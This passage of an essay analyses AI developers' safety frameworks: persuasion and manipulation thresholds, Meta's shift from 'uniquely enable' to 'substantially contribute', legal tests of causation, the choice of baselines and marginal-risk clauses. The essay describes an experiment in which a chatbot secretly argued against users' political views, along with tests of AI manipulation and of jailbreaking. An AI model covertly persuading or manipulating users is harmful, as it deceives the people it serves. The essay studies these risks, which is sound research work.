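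However, telling a model to persuade with information does not always make it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had linked persuasion to the number of factual claims in a conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le tried the same approach by instructing models to persuade with information. The instruction made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

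#### How often it reaches people

All these experiments paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Outside an experiment, someone has to get people to start one. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68 in total, of which computing was only about $0.05, so free AI would hardly have reduced the cost.

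They estimated from these trials that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. The comparison depends heavily on their assumptions that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, advertising would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

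The best test of everyday use came in November 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
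- A control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining participants used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the question, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

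Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Basic income seldom fit into the conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. If the people who saw no mention were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was still only about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a full argument.

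AI has thus made persuasive conversations much more effective, but it has not yet increased how many of them people have. This supports OpenAI's view that persuasion is not currently a catastrophic risk. It is a weaker reason for leaving persuasion out of the framework, because a framework is supposed to set thresholds before models reach them. The experiment also covered only one little-discussed policy and used a chatbot instructed to be subtle. People who seek political advice from a chatbot, or who have grown attached to one, may be easier to persuade.

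#### Google's treatment of manipulation

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz complained that other developers' frameworks lacked it too. Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

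Google accepts much of OpenAI's reasoning but draws a different conclusion. It says that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than other harms and that society can defend itself. Google treats these as reasons against very costly security for the model's weights, but it still includes manipulation in its framework. It recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for models that help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

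Google DeepMind also tests for manipulation. The investment task was part of a set of nine studies, with 10,101 participants in total, that also covered public policy and health. In the policy studies, the model outperformed the information cards on three of four measures. In health, the results were mixed, and in one condition the cards did more than the model to strengthen people's existing views. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes these tests as the foundation for how the company checks its models, but warns that results from a controlled setting may not predict real-world behaviour.

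The tests also do not reliably separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, but their main measure of success counts any change of belief or behaviour, including one that follows from good arguments. They separately counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, but a model that used more of them was not consistently more successful. Google can therefore measure how much a model influences people better than it can measure how much of that influence is manipulation.

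### Software vulnerabilities

The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, according to a November report on the news site Clubic. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the 1.4% share is accurate for both years, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the 2026 vulnerabilities and fewer than 700 of those from 2025. The number of exploited flaws would then have doubled along with the number of known ones, even though the share stayed the same. The share for 2026 may also rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws that became known in the autumn.

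Even so, harm may not double when the number of exploited flaws doubles, because some flaws expose a handful of computers and others expose millions. Recorded flaws are also ones that somebody has reported, often so that the software's maker can fix them. AI reveals flaws that already existed, and whether this helps attackers or defenders more depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the fix.

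Safety frameworks already account for this kind of acceleration. OpenAI worries that more attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Meta uses time as a measure in one of its scenarios, where AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Meta also says that once a model reaches its threshold, the company will study whether attackers or defenders gain more. That is the right comparison, and it can't be made from the number of known flaws or the share that are exploited.

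### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are as old a danger as any in these frameworks, but developers give other reasons for setting them apart. Meta says the main bottleneck is access to materials, rather than the expert knowledge an AI model could provide. OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as fissile material and specialised equipment, along with the secrecy that keeps it from studying the risk fully.

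Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a project can save no more than the time that part takes, which is why materials matter so much. Suppose a group needs three years for design work and twelve years to obtain the material and build the weapon. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the project takes 12.3 years instead of 15. Even if AI did the design work instantly, the project would still take twelve years. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as obtaining materials takes most of the time and AI doesn't help with it.

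This is an argument about plausibility, namely that AI would not add much to the risk. The argument about classified knowledge is that the company cannot measure what AI would add. Neither argument is about novelty. An AI model that let a small group build a bomb would clearly be net new, and OpenAI's description of the risk also covers a model that could "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat without detection.

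The two arguments should lead to different decisions. If materials are the bottleneck, a developer can safely give the risk a low priority until AI helps people obtain or produce them. If secrecy is the problem, the risk might be high without the developer knowing, and the remedy is to work with people who have access to the secrets. OpenAI says it will work with American national security officials. Google keeps nuclear weapons in the same category as chemical and biological ones, so a developer need not move them because of the bottleneck.

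### Who should deal with accelerated harms

The case for excluding accelerated harms from safety frameworks is strongest when the harms are frequent and individually small. Banks, police forces, electoral authorities and software makers already deal with such harms, and developers can learn from them as they happen. If scammers start to use a model, the developer can study the early cases, close the accounts and change its safeguards before the scams become widespread. It cannot take this approach to engineered pandemics, because the first one may be catastrophic.

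Other company policies may also suit these harms better. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning apply whatever the model's capability, while a framework threshold has no effect until a model reaches it. Velez and colleagues add that effective persuasion is open, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to put customers off. Meta also relies on other processes for catastrophic harms that don't meet its criteria.

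But these processes do not commit a company to withhold anything. The framework led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and to monitor every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI has set no level of persuasive ability that would trigger similar measures. Its separate framework for legal obligations does cover harmful manipulation, so the gap is in its voluntary commitments.

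Existing institutions are similarly limited. A bank can block a suspicious payment, but only the developer can delay the release of a model that will double the number of such payments, and other people suffer most of the harm if it does not. To learn from early cases, the developer must also be able to see them and respond, which it cannot do once people are running the model on their own computers.

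But halting a release is a crude remedy for persuasion or fraud. The AI in the debating experiments won by quickly giving people a lot of relevant information, which most users also want from it. A company could not remove that ability without making the model worse for everybody. It makes more sense to delay a release until specific safeguards are ready, such as limits on automated accounts or monitoring for scam conversations.

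Google's approach to manipulation allows for this. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before the model's public release. The commitment has a loophole, since Google may cite the weak safeguards on other companies' models as a reason to accept more risk, but the company must still look for the capability and justify its decision. OpenAI could make the same commitment for persuasion, supported by regular tests of how much a conversation with its models changes people's views and data on how often such conversations take place.

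## From "uniquely enables" to "substantially contributes"

A developer that covers a harm must decide how much a model has to contribute to that harm before the developer acts. In February 2025, Meta's most serious risk level required that a model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that model. In April 2026, Meta lowered the main standard to "substantially contribute" and softened its response to models that meet it. The older standard has a serious flaw because, if two models can each make the same attack possible, neither uniquely enables it, even though the attack would be impossible without at least one of them.

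### From an outcome to a risk level

Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent rather than with what models can do, because the catastrophes change less as the technology develops. Its assessment has four steps:

1. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little or moderate skill.
2. With the help of experts, it describes threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome. In one, a small group of such people learns enough science to carry out complex laboratory work.
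3. It identifies the enabling capabilities a model would need, such as explaining technical material to a non-expert.
4. It tests the model for those capabilities and assigns a risk level of moderate, high or critical.

Meta's early tests are meant to rule out danger. If a model lacks the enabling capabilities, Meta continues training it and checks again later. If the model has them, the company runs harder tests, which may include uplift studies. Extensive chemistry knowledge alone therefore does not make a model count as dangerous. But the method depends on a complete list of scenarios, and in 2026 Meta acknowledged that it could not claim to have anticipated them all.

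### The 2025 test for the critical level

In 2025, Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model was critical if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is a claim of necessity, meaning that removing the model and changing nothing else would prevent the scenario.

A critical model could not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Each threat scenario covered an essential part of the route to disaster, and other parts might still be out of reach. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and take these steps:

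- Reduce the risk to moderate, as far as possible.
- Look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe.
- If there were any, add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and assess the model again.
- If there were none, keep looking for safeguards and leave development paused until it had found adequate ones.

A newly found barrier could move the model down to high. Suppose a model can teach novices to produce a toxin, and Meta's scenario covers only production. Meta then finds that novices have no way to spread the toxin, so production alone no longer looks sufficient for a catastrophe. It adds a scenario for spreading the toxin. If the model cannot help with that, Meta can rate it high and resume development, but still cannot release it in that state.

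The reasoning is valid, because a catastrophe that needs several steps cannot happen if one of them is impossible. But Meta would look for extra barriers just after an expensive model had reached the critical level, when it had the strongest motive to find one. Almost any attack involves some further difficulty that could be presented as a barrier. It would have been safer to list all the barriers before testing the model.

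### Two models that would each suffice

Suppose companies A and B each build a model that can guide a novice through a chemical attack, and that having both models helps an attacker no more than having one.

| Models available | Chance of an attack, per year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| A only | 5% |
| B only | 5% |
| Both | 5% |

When both models are available, removing either one leaves the chance of an attack at 5%, so neither is necessary and each has a marginal risk of zero. A company that looked only for uniquely enabling models would find none, even though the two together have made an attack fifty times as likely.

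The order of release also matters. If model A comes out a month before model B, A is uniquely enabling when it is released and B is not. But "would not occur" refers to the future, so A's developer can make nearly the same excuse as B's if it expects B to appear soon. If both developers reason this way, both release their models, as each predicted the other would.

Real models are rarely perfect substitutes. One may be free to download while the other refuses dangerous requests, and a second model gives an attacker another chance if the first company closes their account. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to whether one model can replace another. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduces the company's most capable models so far, observes that two models often have similar benchmark scores even though one seems to handle a much wider range of unfamiliar tasks. A developer therefore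 needs more than similar scores to argue that a rival's model makes its own unnecessary to an attacker.

Meta may have intended a comparison with a world without frontier AI. Elsewhere in the 2025 framework, it asks how far "a frontier AI" would uniquely enable a scenario. On that reading, A and B would both be critical, and the problem would not arise.

But the definition refers to "this particular model", and Meta describes uplift studies similarly, with a control group that has access to textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If the control group already has A, B may show no uplift and be rated only moderate. Meta kept this description in 2026, so a study run as described could miss the danger from a second model even under the new standard.

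### Three tests of causation

Courts have long faced the same problem. They usually test causation by considering whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This "but-for" test works well in most cases but fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In the standard example, two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned down anyway.

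The Supreme Court of Minnesota considered such a case in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920). A fire started by a railway engine had apparently merged with other fires and burned the plaintiff's property. The court upheld a verdict against the railway and approved a jury instruction that made the railway liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

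This became known as the substantial-factor test. It prevents both fire-starters from escaping liability, but it does not define "substantial". The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American law, adopted the test in 1934 and dropped it as a test of factual causation in 2010, partly because it had caused confusion.

The United States Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man had died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and the experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The government argued that it was enough that the heroin contributed to his death. The Court disagreed and applied the but-for test. Justice Scalia asked whether making a death 50%, 15% or 5% more likely would count as contributing. The same question arises when deciding whether an AI model has contributed to a harm.

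The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more precise alternative in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set", meaning that some set of the conditions actually present was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that element.

In the example of the two models, suppose that a willing novice and the right ingredients are also present. The but-for test removes A from the whole situation:

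{A, B, novice, ingredients} → {B, novice, ingredients}

The remaining conditions still suffice for an attack, so A is not a cause. The NESS test instead starts with a smaller set that includes A but not B:

{A, novice, ingredients} → {novice, ingredients}

The smaller set is sufficient with A and insufficient without it, so A is a cause. The same reasoning applies to B.

| Test | Are A and B causes? | Nearest wording from Meta |
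|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is | "Would not occur without this particular model" (2025) |
| Substantial factor | Both are, if their contributions are large enough | "Material factor" (2026) |
| NESS | Both are | None of the thresholds, but the threat scenarios have a similar structure |

Meta calls its threat scenarios "potentially sufficient" to produce a catastrophe and the enabling capabilities "essential" to those scenarios. A model that supplies one of those capabilities closely resembles a necessary element of a sufficient set, regardless of what other models exist. The 2025 threshold departed from this structure because it depended on whether the scenario needed one particular model.

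The NESS test would not make a good threshold by itself because it doesn't measure how much each element contributes. The novice's computer and electricity supply may also be necessary elements of a sufficient set, but nobody would rate them critical. A developer needs to measure how much its model helps. The term "material factor" at least reflects this, although Meta gives no general figure for what counts as material.

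The but-for test is still useful to a developer, who, unlike a court, has to decide what to do next. Withholding A may prevent nothing if anyone can already download B. But the test is a poor measure of how dangerous A is, since A does not become less capable when B is released.

### Telling high from critical in 2025

One objection to the 2025 framework is that its high and critical levels were hard to tell apart, although the basic distinction was clear enough. A high-risk model gave attackers "significant uplift" without enabling them to carry out a threat scenario, while a critical model enabled them to carry it out. If an attack involves ten tasks and a group can do six alone, a model that brings the total to nine is high, and one that brings it to ten may be critical.

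The distinction between enabling an attack and making it easier is much less clear when success is a matter of probability. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of completing all ten tasks from 1% to 20%. On a strict reading of the necessity test, the model could not be critical, because the group might have succeeded without it. Meta said the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive figures for uplift, so it left the judgement to experts and senior managers. The objection is therefore fair for borderline cases.

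The definitions also left a gap between the two levels. A high-risk model did not enable any threat scenario, and a critical model *uniquely* enabled at least one. A model that enabled a scenario another model also enabled fit neither description. The two equally capable models fall into this gap. Meta's staff would probably have rated such a model at least high, but the definitions did not require it.

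The choice between the two levels made little immediate difference to the public, because Meta would not release a model at either level without reducing the risk. It mattered mainly inside the company, where a critical rating would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. Because stopping development is expensive, the unclear boundary between the levels was a problem.

### What changed in April 2026

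Meta made "substantially contribute" the primary standard for both levels and defined it as being a "material factor" in an outcome. "Uniquely enable" is now only one of two ways to reach the critical level. Meta still defines it as being an "essential controlling factor", but removed the sentence about what would not occur without the model. Meta also kept the net new criterion alongside the wider standard.

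| Level | Condition in 2025 | Measure in 2025 | Condition in 2026 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
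| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy |

The new wording closes the gap between the levels, because a model that could enable a scenario is a material factor in it even if another model could do the same. The boundary between high and critical now depends mostly on when the harm could occur. A model is rated high if the danger comes from deploying it, and critical if the danger arises during development, for example because the model acts on its own or somebody steals its weights.

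This boundary is clearer in principle, but the risk of theft blurs it. Anyone who stole a high-risk model during development would have it without the safeguards that make it fit for release. Whether such a model is critical therefore depends on both what it can do and how likely it is to be stolen.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the changes, called the new framework "more rigorous". That description fits the standard, which covers more models than before. Meta also added loss of control to the framework and promised to publish a preparedness report on its tests and decisions with each frontier release. But the new framework replaced "stop" and "do not release" with permission to proceed once safeguards are in place.

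The consequences changed less than the labels suggest. In 2025, Meta already planned to reduce high-risk models to moderate risk so that it could release them, and it could resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate safeguards. In 2026, Meta still describes the security that some critical models need as "functionally incompatible with continued active development". If Meta cannot mitigate a risk in a proposed deployment, it cannot meet its own condition for going ahead.

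Meta's default has changed from halting development unless there is a case for resuming it to allowing development under certain conditions. One of those conditions is looser in the threshold table than in the main text. The table allows continued development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the text requires Meta to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The exchange is defensible, because a standard that applies to many models can't sensibly require a company to stop development each time, and such a rule would tempt the company not to find that its models met the standard. But safety then depends mostly on the safeguards. As an example of what it would accept for biology, Meta says that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, which would allow harmful answers to up to one request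 in five. The required share falls to 40% when people use known tricks to get around the safeguards.

### How Meta applies the new standard

Meta first reported on the new standard in April 2026, for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. Meta found only that it could not rule out Muse Spark substantially contributing to an attack. That condition is easier to meet than a finding that the model would contribute, and it shifts the burden of proof onto the claim that the model is safe.

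The most relevant evidence came from tasks that are normally obstacles to a chemical or biological attack. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they averaged at least half the points. Meta also tested three unnamed open-weight models, the strongest of which did about as well as Muse Spark.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model |
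|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Meta could have argued under the 2025 test that Muse Spark did not uniquely enable anything, because people could already download a model about as useful. It still rated Muse Spark high under the 2026 standard.

The scores are rough. Experts disagreed about how to design and mark the tasks, and the strongest open-weight model marked all the answers, including its own, so its own scores may be too high. Meta also tested the models without tools such as internet access, and they would probably have done better with them.

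Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, applies the standard in the same way to cybersecurity. Meta could not rule out that the new version was high-risk before safeguards, even though it was well behind the best models:

- On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded 59.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta placed its own model in the "mid-field".
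- On ExploitGym, which requires working attacks, it solved 5 of 869 tasks within two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216.

A model of middling capability could hardly be uniquely enabling when stronger ones are available. The stronger models' safeguards did not put them out of an attacker's reach. In one of Meta's tests of cyber misuse, attempts to get forbidden help succeeded 39.1% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 2.8% with Muse Spark 1.1. Meta nevertheless adopted the high rating as a precaution, added safeguards and released the model. It also kept Muse Spark's original ratings for a version that uses several AI agents to reason at length, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

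But Meta has not applied the standard consistently. In April, it rated the original Muse Spark moderate for cybersecurity. For attacks on computer networks, it had a good reason independent of other companies' models: Muse Spark completed none of the ten multi-stage attacks in the tests. For fraud, Meta relied partly on a comparison, saying that Muse Spark's ability to deceive people in conversation was roughly within the range of comparable models and was not a "step-change".

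Muse Spark scored 57.3 on that test, while the three open-weight models in the comparison scored between 41.2 and 54.0. In biology, a similar result from an open-weight model had not lowered Muse Spark's rating. If the same reasoning applied to fraud, Meta would have to ask whether a model with that score could be a material factor in large-scale scams, regardless of what other models can do.

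## Choosing the baseline

Developers can choose from at least five baselines, and the choice can determine whether a result looks alarming or trivial. Meta in effect used two baselines for Muse Spark, because it counted the scores of comparable models in Muse Spark's favour for fraud but not for biology.

### Five baselines for one model

A developer could compare a new model with:

- the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021, before ChatGPT existed
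- today's world without advanced AI, which has newer laboratory equipment and databases but no capable chatbots
- the internet as it is, including search engines that answer many questions with AI-written summaries
- existing AI models, such as the developer's own model from last year
- a particular rival's model, often the strongest on the market.

A baseline tied to what was available in a particular year stays fixed. Baselines tied to the internet, existing models or rivals' models are rolling, and rise as AI improves. A baseline of a world without AI also changes, but only as other technology does.

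Suppose a developer asks novices to plan difficult laboratory work, and 40% succeed with its new model. The success rate would be 10% with the tools of 2021, 15% with today's search engines, 30% with the developer's model from last year and 38% with a rival's model. The developer's policy is to act if a model at least doubles the success rate.

| Baseline | Success at the baseline | Uplift from the new model | Ratio | Verdict |
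|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 30 points | 4.0 | Act |
| Today's world without AI | 10–15% (a guess) | 25–30 points | 2.7–4.0 | Act |
| Today's search engines | 15% | 25 points | 2.7 | Act |
| Last year's model | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 | Do not act |
| A rival's model | 38% | 2 points | 1.05 | Do not act |

The novices do equally well in every row. A different threshold could change some verdicts but not the order of the rows. If the developer acted on any uplift above 5 points, it would act in every case except the comparison with the rival.

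The choice of baseline also affects whether the developer can detect any uplift. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs only about 30 people in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 40%, but more than 9,000 to detect a rise from 38% to 40%. A small trial against a rival's model would therefore probably show no significant uplift, regardless of what the new model could do.

The comparison with 2021 shows how far AI and other new tools have raised a novice's chances. The comparison with the rival shows what would change if the developer withheld only this model, assuming novices could get the rival's model instead. Both comparisons are useful, but the 2-point figure does not show that the model is safe.

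A fixed-year baseline suits capability thresholds best, because a developer can't lower a model's rating by comparing it with the developer's own previous release. But nobody can fully recreate the tools of 2021, since websites have changed and participants have since learned from AI. A fixed-year baseline also counts other progress as uplift from AI. If laboratory suppliers make a difficult step easier, novices will do better than in 2021 even if the model doesn't help with that step.

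Removing only AI from today's world avoids the second weakness but worsens the first, because AI has become part of so many other tools. This baseline becomes more speculative each year. Researchers can ban chatbots from a trial, but they cannot easily remove AI-written pages from the web or find out what search engines would look like if nobody had developed language models.

### Which baselines developers use

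The main frameworks do not agree on a baseline, and most of them use more than one.

| Framework | Comparison | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Help for novices with known biological and chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | AI self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers, and the pace of progress, in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Public information or search engines |
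| Meta, 2026 | Net new criterion | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| Meta, 2026 | Uplift studies | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, 2026 | Misuse thresholds | A world without generative AI |

A baseline set at a past date can still include AI. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold compares the company's researchers with their 2024 baseline. They already had AI coding assistants that year, so the threshold measures what a model adds to earlier AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at which a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would "otherwise" need to develop a novel weapon. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. This fixed baseline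 includes AI and should be easier to recreate than a world without AI, if researchers can still run the old models.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses two baselines on a single scale. A model belongs in Tier 1 for chemical and biological risks if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines. It belongs in Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. As search engines incorporate more AI, a model could fit both descriptions, because it could offer little advantage over today's search engines but meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. A cautious reader would put such a model in Tier 2, but OpenAI does not say which description takes priority.

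The baseline is also hard to define for AI research, because nobody knows how fast the field would now be moving without AI's help. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

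Suppose that progress once ran at 10 units a year and would now fall to 5 without AI, because other sources of improvement are shrinking. With AI, it stays at 10. AI has doubled progress compared with what it would be today without AI, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not consider the threshold met in such a case, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration and a steady pace gives little reason to expect it. Using the earlier pace as the baseline is sensible for this purpose, but it means that a company could owe half of its progress to AI and still be below the threshold.

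### Meta's changing reference points

In 2026, Meta took general-purpose AI out of the baseline for its net new criterion and made a similar change to its cybersecurity scenarios. In 2025, Meta asked whether AI could carry out an attack for much less than the black-market price of such services. In 2026, it asks whether AI could do so with significantly less cost or time than would be feasible "within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities".

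The black-market price is a rolling baseline because criminals use AI too. Suppose an attack cost $10,000 to buy before AI, criminals' use of AI then cut the price to $2,000, and a new model can do the job for $1,500. That is 25% less than the current price but 85% less than the price without AI. Under the 2025 wording, the more AI had already helped criminals, the harder it became for the next model to count as dangerous.

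The advantage of the old wording was that investigators can find out what criminals charge, but not what they would charge in a world without AI. Prices from a fixed year would be both observable and stable, but Meta did not use them.

The new wording also has a drafting problem. Meta's glossary defines "Frontier AI" as a highly capable model "that we are developing for deployment", so an ecosystem without Frontier AI is literally one that lacks Meta's own new models but still contains everyone else's. Meta almost certainly means a world without any company's advanced models, which would match its net new criterion. It should say so, because the literal reading would put rivals' models back in the baseline.

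The control group in Meta's uplift studies, however, has access to existing AI models. In the novice example, Meta might find the outcome net new because only 10% to 15% of novices could succeed without AI, but then find an uplift of just 2 points because the control group had the rival's model. Meta could resolve this conflict by adding a group without AI, which would let Meta measure both what AI adds in total and what the new model adds beyond existing models.

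#### Which models the framework covers

In 2025, Meta also compared its models with its rivals' before applying any of these tests. Its framework's glossary limited the scope to models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only equalled the best on the market was not "frontier AI", however dangerous it was. The introduction included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and Meta did not explain the difference. Under either wording, a company slightly behind the leader could have released a dangerous model without applying its own thresholds.

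Meta closed most of this gap in 2026. The framework now covers a model if any of the following is true:

- It is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the framework's risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.
- It is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.
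- Meta used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.

The comparison with models that Meta has already found dangerous is the most useful of these changes, because it keeps equally capable successors within the framework even if dozens of other companies have caught up. The computing threshold does not depend on rivals at all.

Meta also changed how it chooses safeguards. In 2025, it based them partly on the safeguards of existing models in the same class, so weak protection elsewhere could have justified weak protection at Meta. The corresponding passage in 2026 no longer mentions other models' safeguards. Meta still tests comparable models and now promises to publish the results, so outsiders can see the comparison, but the rating does not depend on it.

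### When a rival raises the baseline

Other developers say explicitly what they may do if a rival releases a dangerous model. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "Marginal risk", allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in an area under certain conditions. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support the claim that they are.

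Fortune summarised the section by reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. It omitted that the rival must lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards but must still keep some.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using section 4.3. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how well other companies protect their models. None of the three conditions applies to this step. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, along with any other context that was decisive, so it should disclose when a decision depended mainly on a rival's model, but it might not when the decision depended on that model only partly.

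#### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) focused on the risk from the company's own models. It described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

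Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

The current version, 3.4, allows Anthropic to argue that its own models add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on this argument while the risk from the industry as a whole is high, it must publish an analysis that covers:

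- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument that marginal risk is low plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company, as well as by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, jokingly summarised the reasoning behind a low marginal risk as a claim that other developers are worse.

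These rules are stricter than OpenAI's about who must agree and what the company must explain. Unlike OpenAI, however, Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective than the rival it cites, which makes its rules weaker in an important respect. Its promises about competitors cover other situations, mostly those involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

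| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly has the lead | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay as needed |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay as needed |
| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is my-rival-is-worse territory, and it is where a marginal-risk argument is most useful to the company.

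Anthropic could still choose to pause in that situation, and it says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even where no promise applies.

#### Google and the European code

Google's equivalent of OpenAI's section 4.3 is a loophole that lets its safety cases take other companies' weak safeguards into account. Outsiders would find it harder to notice Google using this loophole, because OpenAI has to announce when it uses section 4.3.

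The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lets a developer do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must itself pose acceptable risks, so a competitor's model that poses unacceptable risks cannot serve as the baseline, even if it is widely used. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's capabilities and safeguards to make the comparison, so in practice it will usually choose one of its own earlier models.

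### Whether anyone has used these clauses

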